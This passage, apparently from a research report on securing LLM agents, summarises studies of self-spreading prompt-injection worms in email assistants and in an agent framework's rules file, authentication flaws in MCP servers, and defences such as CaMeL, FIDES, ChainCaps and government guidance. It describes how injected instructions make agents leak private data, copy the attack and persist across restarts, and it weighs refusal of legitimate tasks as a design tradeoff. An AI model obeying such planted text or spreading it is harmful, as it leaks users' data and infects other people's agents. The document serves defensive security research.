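An attack can also spread between agents that belong to different people. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) tests this with email assistants that store incoming messages and retrieve relevant ones when drafting new emails. The attacker's email contains a jailbreak, an instruction to copy the whole text into the output, and a harmful instruction, such as to include private details. The user sends the resulting draft, and the recipient's assistant stores it.

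For the attack to spread, the assistant has to retrieve the malicious email, copy it exactly and carry out the harmful instruction. In tests using 100 emails from each of 20 employees of the energy company Enron, with the assistant retrieving 20 emails for each draft, all three happened about 20% of the time for replies and for drafts that expanded on a user's text. An infected user would therefore infect about one new assistant for every five such emails.

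In another test, the researchers assumed that each assistant had already retrieved the malicious email. The email copied itself and included private data over 90% of the time until the 11th step of the chain. By the 20th step, the rate had dropped to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails the model received.

The version of *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025) presented at the CCS security conference reports that each infected assistant infected 20 more within one to three days. At one infection per five emails, infecting 20 assistants would take about 100 emails to different people, so the speed of the spread depends heavily on how many emails the user writes.

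The stolen details went to the next recipients, not to the attacker. The researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the victim does not have to open a link or an attachment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the application still has to store and retrieve the malicious text. The experiment used a purpose-built email application, and the review describes it as evidence that such a worm is feasible, not that one has been found on public email systems.

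Cohen and colleagues also built a detector that looks for unusual similarity between a model's input and output. It caught every worm in their main test and flagged 1.5% of harmless emails. Someone who sends 40 emails a day would get a false alarm roughly every two days.

### A worm in an existing agent framework

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) carried out a similar attack on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework with over 40,000 active installations. Each OpenClaw agent loads a file of operating rules at the start of every session. The attack gets the agent to add the worm to this file, so the worm survives a restart. The infected agent then passes the worm to other agents in shared chats.

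The researchers ran 2,250 trials in an isolated network, using five models. An attack counted as successful only if the worm stayed in the file, ran its harmful command after a restart and spread in a later message. This happened in 63% of trials overall, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. The attacker had up to three attempts per trial, and for Kimi-K2.5 the extra attempts raised the success rate from 22% to 40%.

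The worm spread most reliably when one agent recommended an infected skill package to another. In chains limited to five steps, the skill version spread an average of 4.8 steps, compared with 3.0 for a version sent as a chat message. Models tended to paraphrase the chat message, which made its instructions vaguer with each copy.

Blocking unapproved shell commands stopped the harmful command but not the infection. The worm still entered the rules file in 75% of trials and spread in 70%, compared with 79% and 76% without the restriction. An agent that looks harmless to its owner can therefore infect others. Running all tools in a sandbox that discarded changes to the rules file stopped the worm completely, but none of the 82 readable configuration files found on GitHub had this setting on. Those files may not be typical of private installations.

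A simple estimate of whether a worm will keep spreading is:

```
New infections per infected agent = k × s

k = uninfected agents it contacts in one round
s = chance of infecting each one
```

If each infected agent contacts five others per round, the 63% success rate gives about 3.2 new infections per infected agent. The number of infected agents grows if this figure is above 1 and owners clean up few infections. Zhang, Wei and colleagues used a more detailed version of this calculation to project outbreaks across 40,000 agents. The projection is much weaker evidence than the trials because it assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts, and because the test network had no people who might notice a strange request to edit an agent's rules.

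### Delegated credentials and missing logins

An agent often reaches a user's account through a chain of services. For example, a user might connect an agent to an MCP server for Notion, an application for notes and documents. The server then gets its own credential to act on the user's Notion account, which is called *delegated authorization*. The server is now a deputy, so it has to check who is calling it and which user's credential to use for that caller.

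Many servers do not even ask who is calling. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find possible MCP servers, then contacted each one to confirm that it was live. They identified 7,973:

| How the server checks its caller | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
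| No check | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A server that doesn't check who is connecting lets anyone on the internet call its tools. Most of the unprotected servers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so 40.55% overstates the share that exposes anything valuable. One exception let anyone who connected search more than 5,000 records in a company's internal customer database, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

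*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, but this figure includes servers protected by API keys. The comparable share in the larger survey is 69.55%, and the two studies chose their servers differently, so the higher figure does not show that security has worsened. More worryingly, *Exposed by Design* found 687 command-running tools that required no login across a wider set of 640 servers. An attacker could call these tools directly, without misleading a model.

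OAuth is safe only if the server implements it correctly. When a user approves access, the service sends a one-time code to a return address that the agent's software registered in advance. The software exchanges this code for an access token. On 114 of the 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues could test fully, anyone could register any return address. An attacker could register their own address, send a victim a link to the genuine login page, and receive the code when the victim approved access.

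All 119 servers had at least one flaw, with 325 confirmed in total. The researchers tested only servers that let new software register automatically and required no special access, so the result may not hold for the other OAuth servers in the survey, especially those inside companies with strict access controls.

A login check would not have prevented the GitHub attack, because the agent was using its user's valid credentials. Login checks can also fail on the servers described in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), which store a permission for the whole server instead of for the caller who obtained it. If Alice approves access to her files, a later call from Bob's agent may use her permission without asking. This is closer to Hardy's compiler than to a persuaded agent, because the mistake is in fixed code. Developers can correct it by storing each permission with the caller's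 identity and checking that identity on every call.

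## Limiting the damage a compromised component can do

Every defence covered so far fails against some attacks. Scanners miss some poisoned descriptions, models trained to resist injected instructions still follow some of them, and the owner of a signed package can make the next release malicious. A developer can instead assume that some component will fail and design the rest of the system to limit the harm.

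### Controls around each tool

Suppose the weather tool in the Paris example runs on the user's computer and an attacker controls it. The tool could read the user's SSH key, include an instruction to email a stranger in its result, or report 35 degrees instead of 15. Developers commonly use four controls to limit the damage such a tool can do.

*Least privilege* means giving each component only the access its job requires. The weather tool could run under an account that cannot open the user's files, and the agent's email credential could permit sending only to the user's contacts. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that restricts the files and network addresses a program can use. With *typed results*, ordinary software checks each result before the model reads it and accepts only a fixed form, which for the weather tool is a single number. *User approval* means the framework executes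 a call only after a person consents.

| Control | The code reads the SSH key | The result contains an instruction to email a stranger | The result is 35 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Stops it | Stops it if the agent can email only contacts | No effect |
| Sandbox | Stops it if the key is outside the sandbox | No effect | No effect |
| Typed result | No effect | Stops it | No effect, because 35 is a plausible number |
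| Approval of each email | No effect | Stops it if the user notices the address | Stops it only if the user doubts the temperature |

None of the four controls would have stopped the malicious version of `postmark-mcp`. Least privilege would have allowed it to send email because that was its job, and a sandbox would have had to let it reach Postmark's servers. Its result was true and had the right form, and the call that the user approved named only Bob. The controls could still have limited the loss to the emails that passed through it.

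These restrictions also make an agent less useful. Kim and colleagues describe seven ways an agent can be more or less flexible, including its choice of tools, its memory and who defines its workflow. More flexibility in any of them gives an attacker more opportunities.

In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) build several of these controls into an agent framework. The model proposes a call, and the host application decides whether to execute it and records the decision so that people can later reconstruct what happened. Jin and colleagues present this as making agents easier to govern and inspect, and claim no formal guarantee of safety.

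### Approval fatigue

User approval is the easiest of the four controls to add, but it depends on the user's attention. The programmer Simon Willison predicted "dialog fatigue" in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), in which users learn to click "OK" as fast as they can. An agent that asks for approval 40 times a day makes 10,000 requests in a year of 250 working days. If one is malicious, the user probably has to catch it after approving thousands of harmless ones.

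An attacker can also make a harmful request look reasonable. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, points out that an agent may give a misleading reason for a call or spread a dangerous action over several steps that each look harmless.

These are arguments, not measurements of how often people approve harmful calls. The README study described earlier comes closest to measuring this. None of its 15 participants spotted the planted instructions, but the study did not test people who had already answered hundreds of requests. Approval will probably work better if software asks rarely and only about calls that carry real risk, which requires a way to recognize those calls.

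### The two-model pattern

Willison proposed dividing the agent's work between two language models. The *planning model* receives the user's request and can call tools. Only the *quarantined model* reads untrusted text, and it has no tools. The framework passes material between them and refers to it by variable names, much as HuggingGPT used placeholders.

For the request "Summarize my latest email", the steps are:

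1. The planning model asks for the latest email. The framework fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The planning model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`, without seeing what the variable contains.
3. The framework gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
4. The planning model asks the framework to display `$VAR2`, and the framework shows the summary to the user.

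If the email contains an instruction to delete the user's mailbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot delete anything. The one exception to this separation is that when the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed list of categories, the framework can check that its answer is on the list and then show it to the planning model.

Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planning model undoes the protection. The summary can also harm the user. If it includes an image whose web address contains private data, displaying the image sends that data to whoever runs the server at that address, so the framework has to restrict links and images too. The summary could also persuade the user to copy private text and paste it into a malicious site.

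A more basic flaw is that the quarantined model can still supply a false value. As in HuggingGPT, an attacker cannot add a step to the plan but can change the data that the steps use. If an attacker has altered the text from which the quarantined model extracts Bob's email address, the agent sends Bob's document to the attacker.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind designed CaMeL to fix this flaw. The name stands for "capabilities for machine learning", and capabilities are the references that Hardy recommended for the compiler. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains that the planning model turns the user's request into a short program, which a special interpreter runs. The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks a policy before each tool call.

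In the main example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The document's name and Bob's address are both in the meeting notes. With simplified code and invented function names, the program looks like this:

```
1  notes   = find_recent_meeting_notes()
2  name    = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
3  address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", notes)
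4  doc     = fetch_document(name)
5  send_email(to=address, attachment=doc)
```

Suppose the user's policy allows emails to saved contacts and requires approval for any other address. The next table shows what happens when the program runs on genuine notes and on notes in which an attacker has replaced Bob's address. The values and labels are illustrative.

| Line | Genuine notes | Altered notes | Label |
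|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `notes` | Text with Bob's address | Text with a stranger's address | From the notes file; untrusted |
| 2. `name` | `plan.pdf` | `plan.pdf` | From the notes file; untrusted |
| 3. `address` | `bob@example.com` | `eve@example.net` | From the notes file; untrusted |
| 4. `doc` | The plan | The plan | From the user's drive, selected using the notes; Bob and the user may read it |
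| 5. `send_email` | Bob is a contact, so the email goes out | Eve is not a contact, so the interpreter stops and asks the user | |

The planning model wrote all five lines before the quarantined model read the notes, so an instruction in the notes cannot add a sixth. The planted address reaches line 5, where the policy blocks it. Bob's real address and the planted one get the same label because both come from the notes, and the label only marks the address as needing a check. The policy can distinguish Bob's address from Eve's because only Bob's is in the user's contact list.

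An email would still pass this check if the attacker left Bob's address alone and changed the document's name to `salaries.xlsx`, because Bob is a trusted contact. A second rule could block any email that sends a file to someone who isn't allowed to read it. If the attacker instead named an outdated plan that Bob is allowed to read, both rules would allow the email, and Bob would receive the wrong document.

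CaMeL can also improve privacy. The planning model receives the request but none of the tool results, so its provider doesn't see those results. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be smaller and might run on the user's computer.

The DeepMind paper states that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark", but also that prompt injection remains only partly solved. Users have to write and maintain the policies, and a policy that asks for approval too often brings back approval fatigue. The AgentDojo claim does not show how much ordinary work the restrictions prevent, which Microsoft measured in detail for a similar system.

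### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which uses *information-flow control*, meaning that it labels data by origin and sensitivity and enforces rules on where the data may go. CaMeL also does this, but it writes a whole program first, while FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop and plans one step at a time.

Each piece of data in FIDES has two labels. One records whether it is trusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. When software combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result takes the stricter label of each kind:

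```
x combined with y is trusted only if x and y are both trusted

readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
```

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. FIDES uses these labels to enforce two basic rules:

```
Integrity:        a call with serious consequences may run only if
                  the choice of tool and its arguments are trusted
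Confidentiality:  a call may send data only to people
                  who are allowed to read it
```

Developers can adjust the rules for each tool, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message. Under that rule, FIDES would block sending Bob's document even when the notes were genuine, because his address came from an untrusted file. It would need something like CaMeL's contact list to distinguish genuine notes from tampered ones.

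In an ordinary agent, one untrusted web page makes the whole conversation untrusted, which blocks many later calls. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted values in variables and leaving trusted ones visible. If the planner needs information from a variable, it can query a quarantined model that must return an answer of a specified type. For example, it can check whether any of three emails contains a meeting request and receive only a yes or no. An attacker can influence that answer but can't fit an instruction into a single bit.

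Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and compared it with a basic agent that hides nothing. The table shows how many attacks succeeded and what share of ordinary tasks the agents completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no rules | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
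| Basic, rules enforced | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no rules | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Enforcing the rules on the basic agent cut its average usefulness across the four settings from 84% to 42%. FIDES averaged 50%. It did worse than the basic agent with the rules enforced only in travel, where many of the tools were allowed to run on untrusted data and GPT-4o handled the variables poorly.

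The zeros mean that no attack broke the rules, which is a weaker result than no attack causing harm. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successful attacks on FIDES with its rules enforced, and the researchers removed them by hand. Across all the agents, they excluded attacks that the rules had blocked, actions that the rules allowed, and attacks that altered text without changing which tools the agent used. Attacks that only alter text can still give the user a false result.

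Most of FIDES's failures on ordinary tasks were refusals by design. Many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the integrity rule forbids. Other failures were mistakes by GPT-4o, which confused variable names or made an unnecessary call that exposed it to untrusted data. A better model helps with these mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%, and averaged 16 percentage points more than the basic agent under the same rules.

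*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested the FIDES rules again, also with GPT-4o and with AgentDojo's built-in defence switched on:

| Configuration | Ordinary tasks completed | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in defence alone | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| With the FIDES rules | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| With a policy based on each value's origin | 62.5% | 63.8% |

This test used AgentDojo's standard agent, apparently without FIDES's hidden variables. If so, the 33.2% is more comparable with the basic agent's 42% than with FIDES's 50%. The 62.5% suggests that much of the lost usefulness comes from the choice of rules, not from enforcing rules at all.

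Chrome applies part of the same idea in a working product. Its alignment critic checks the agent's proposed actions without reading the untrusted page. The main agent still reads that page, so the separation is weaker than in CaMeL or FIDES.

### ChainCaps

Labels can also prevent harm from a combination of tools that are each safe alone. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarizes both and emails the summary to a mailing list. The agent has permission for every call, but the salaries should never have left the company. Jiang and colleagues call this *permission laundering*.

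ChainCaps gives each value a *budget*, the set of places it may still go. Whenever a tool combines values, the output keeps only the destinations that all the inputs allowed:

```
B(output) = Pass(tool) ∩ B(input 1) ∩ … ∩ B(input k)
```

Here *B* is a value's budget and *Pass* is the largest budget the tool's output can have. Suppose the agent may only display the salaries to the user, but may display the public figures or send them over the web. The summary's budget is then {display} ∩ {display, send} = {display}, so ChainCaps shows it to the user and blocks the email. A budget can shrink along a chain of tools but cannot grow unless an authorized person issues a signed, single-use exception.

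A similar rule would have stopped the GitHub attack in the previous section. The agent could still read issues, read private repositories and open pull requests, but the rule would not let it put private code in the public repository. Such a rule is more precise than the Rule of Two, which considers everything an agent can do in a session.

Nobody can tell which parts of its input a model used to write a given sentence, so ChainCaps treats all of the input as a possible source. Once the agent has read the salaries, the restrictions on them apply even to an unrelated email. ChainCaps blocked 45% of a set of difficult but legitimate tasks. Resetting the restrictions between tasks reduced this to 20%.

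ChainCaps runs as a *proxy*, a program between the agent and its MCP servers, so neither has to change. It adds a median of 0.13 milliseconds to each call. Jiang and colleagues tested it on 56 attack tasks and 26 ordinary tasks of their own rather than on AgentDojo, with three runs of each:

| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with ChainCaps | Ordinary tasks completed with ChainCaps |
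|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

The attacks that still worked mostly moved data where the proxy could not track it. For example, an agent could write a script that would later run and send the data out. Stopping these attacks requires controls in the operating system or the network, such as a sandbox.

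Jiang and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks against a simplified version of FIDES. On the GPT-5.1 recordings, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of the attacks and the simplified FIDES blocked 16.1%. This is weak evidence that ChainCaps is better than the real FIDES, because the simplified version gave each value a single sensitivity label, while the real one can record a separate set of readers for every value.

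### What the rules let through

None of these systems can check whether a permitted value is true. In the earlier invoice example, a company could reasonably label its exchange-rate tool as trusted. If the tool then returned the false rate, the rules would still allow the payment, because every later step would use data labelled as trusted and the money would go to a genuine supplier. Labelling the tool as untrusted would block that payment, but also every correct payment that depended on an exchange rate.

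A typed answer can also be wrong, even when it leaves no room for an injected instruction, as with a yes or no to "Is this invoice within the budget?" Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could trick the quarantined model into writing an empty summary. They propose a stricter rule that also requires the message itself to be trusted, but this would rule out sending any summary of untrusted emails. Checking the answer against an independent second source is a better defence against false values.

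The rules also protect much less against a malicious tool than against malicious data. FIDES treats tool descriptions as trusted, so its guarantee does not cover poisoned ones. ChainCaps relies on a *manifest* for each tool, a file that lists what the tool may do and where its output may go. Jiang and colleagues state that a malicious server can defeat the policy by hiding what it does or declaring overly generous permissions. They recommend code review and sandboxing for such servers. CaMeL would have approved an email to Bob through `postmark-mcp`, because its interpreter could not detect the extra copy the tool sent.

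An agent's choices alone can leak information. Suppose an agent opens a certain web page only if the user's mailbox contains a medical diagnosis. The request contains no private data, but the page's owner learns something private from receiving it. FIDES does not block such leaks. Costa and colleagues argue that blocking them would essentially mean banning any publicly visible action after the agent reads something confidential.

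#### Someone has to write the policies

Willison had worked on application security for two decades and still found such policies hard to think through, so he doubts that ordinary users will manage. Jiang and colleagues measured how much the quality of the manifests matters:

| Who wrote the manifests | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100% | 100% |
| Authors following a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
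| Authors with a naive approach | 27.3% | 50% |

The naive manifests were worse on both measures, so a badly written policy can be too strict and too lenient at once. The percentages are all consistent with a test of only 11 attacks, so the exact figures may not mean much. But the checklist result supports the defenders' usual reply that most people could start from good defaults. Jiang and colleagues built a program that flags common errors in manifests, and they propose generating manifests automatically from a tool's documentation and behaviour. If an attacker wrote that documentation, a person would still have to check the generated manifests.

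#### Tasks that depend on outside text

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that isolating outside text also blocks genuine information, such as a real approval in their travel-refund example. They expect such cases to become more common as agents take on longer tasks, because an agent may discover halfway through that someone has granted or withdrawn permission.

How much strict separation limits an agent depends on its tasks. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of calls depends on what the tools return. It did in 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks. Strict separation would greatly limit an assistant that carries out instructions in files, but would have little effect on one that mostly summarizes and forwards messages.

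Defenders have two main replies. The first is to check the claim by other means. Besides looking in the company's records, an agent could verify the sender's identity cryptographically or ask the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian agree that this helps and recommend combining a model that judges the context with software that verifies claims, but they add that each check covers only some of the claims an attacker could invent.

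The second reply is that a firm rule can be worth having even if it covers only some tasks. Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks fails as security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. A rule against emailing strangers without approval blocks the thousandth attempt as reliably as the first, whereas an attacker who keeps trying becomes more likely to get past a defence that depends on a model's judgement. The rule also holds if a new attack defeats the model's training. That reliability could well justify refusing some legitimate requests to make a payment or change a password, but probably not to book a restaurant.

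### How well researchers have tested the safeguards

The review by Truong-Le and colleagues gives a wider view of the evidence. They collected 284 distinct attacks and 452 safeguards from sources published up to July 2026. They then recorded 660 pairings in which a source had explicitly linked a safeguard to an attack, and rated the protection wherever someone had tested it:

| Evidence | Pairings | Share of all pairings |
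|---|---|---|
| Strong protection | 32 | 4.8% |
| Partial protection | 107 | 16.2% |
| Limited protection | 139 | 21.1% |
| No direct test | 382 | 57.9% |

Only 278 pairings had a direct test, and 11.5% of those showed strong protection. A "strong" rating meant the safeguard addressed the core of the attack and left it little chance of success under the tested conditions. In one weaker result, two defences against poisoned documents in an agent's search collection gave only limited protection. One filtered out text with unusual perplexity, and the other rephrased the search query.

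These figures do not mean that a typical safeguard has a one-in-nine chance of working well, because authors who present a new attack often test it against simple defences to show that it gets past them, which lowers the share of strong ratings. Authors who present a new defence have the opposite incentive. The ratings also involve judgement. Two people classified the safeguards, and before resolving their differences they agreed on the type of control in 69% of the cases they both classified, and on which part of the system it protected in only 41%.

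The review also shows where researchers have put their effort:

| Purpose of the safeguard | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the attack | 247 | 54.6% |
| Detect it | 141 | 31.2% |
| Contain the damage | 48 | 10.6% |
| Repair what the attacker changed | 14 | 3.1% |
| Support recovery afterwards | 2 | 0.4% |

Containment controls, which include sandboxes, least privilege and user approval, matter most once a component has failed, but they make up only about a tenth of the total. Controls for repair and recovery are rarer still, although an attacker's changes can outlast the attack. For example, someone would have to correct the false ledger entry from the invoice fraud before another agent relied on it, or clean every rules file infected by a worm.

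### US government guidance on MCP

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) offers guidance to organizations that use MCP. Its main criticism is that MCP spread faster than its security developed. The protocol makes important protections, including login checks, optional and does not require access tokens to expire. It also has no standard way for a client and a server to agree at the start on what each user may do. The guidance predates the July revision of MCP, which tightened the rules on credentials.

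The NSA also criticizes how MCP applications handle approval. Once a user has approved a server, it can often gain new abilities or access to more data without further approval. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation, then switched to a malicious one after its second use. The new description made the client expose the user's WhatsApp messages through a separate, trusted server. Pinning the description would have revealed the change.

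Its recommendations largely follow from assuming that a server may be unsafe. Organizations should choose MCP projects that are still maintained, review the code as strictly as they can and run servers locally where possible. They can keep an internal registry of approved servers. They should also define clear boundaries between different kinds of data and the systems that process them. Organizations can implement many of these controls with existing technology, such as proxies and sandboxes, without waiting for the protocol to change.

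The NSA considers detailed logs essential because investigators can't trace an incident across sessions without them. To expose shadowing, the logs would also have to record the tool descriptions the model read.

The same month, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) issued broader guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the guidance contains over 100 recommendations and advises organizations to begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks. Starting with such tasks limits the damage even before an organization adds technical controls, because the agent has little worth attacking.

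In October, US agencies issued two voluntary guidance documents. One, led by CISA and the NSA, covers the sandboxes in which developers test advanced models (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The other, from CISA, the NSA and the standards agency NIST, lists ten practices for handling incidents with rogue agents, from preparation to recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).
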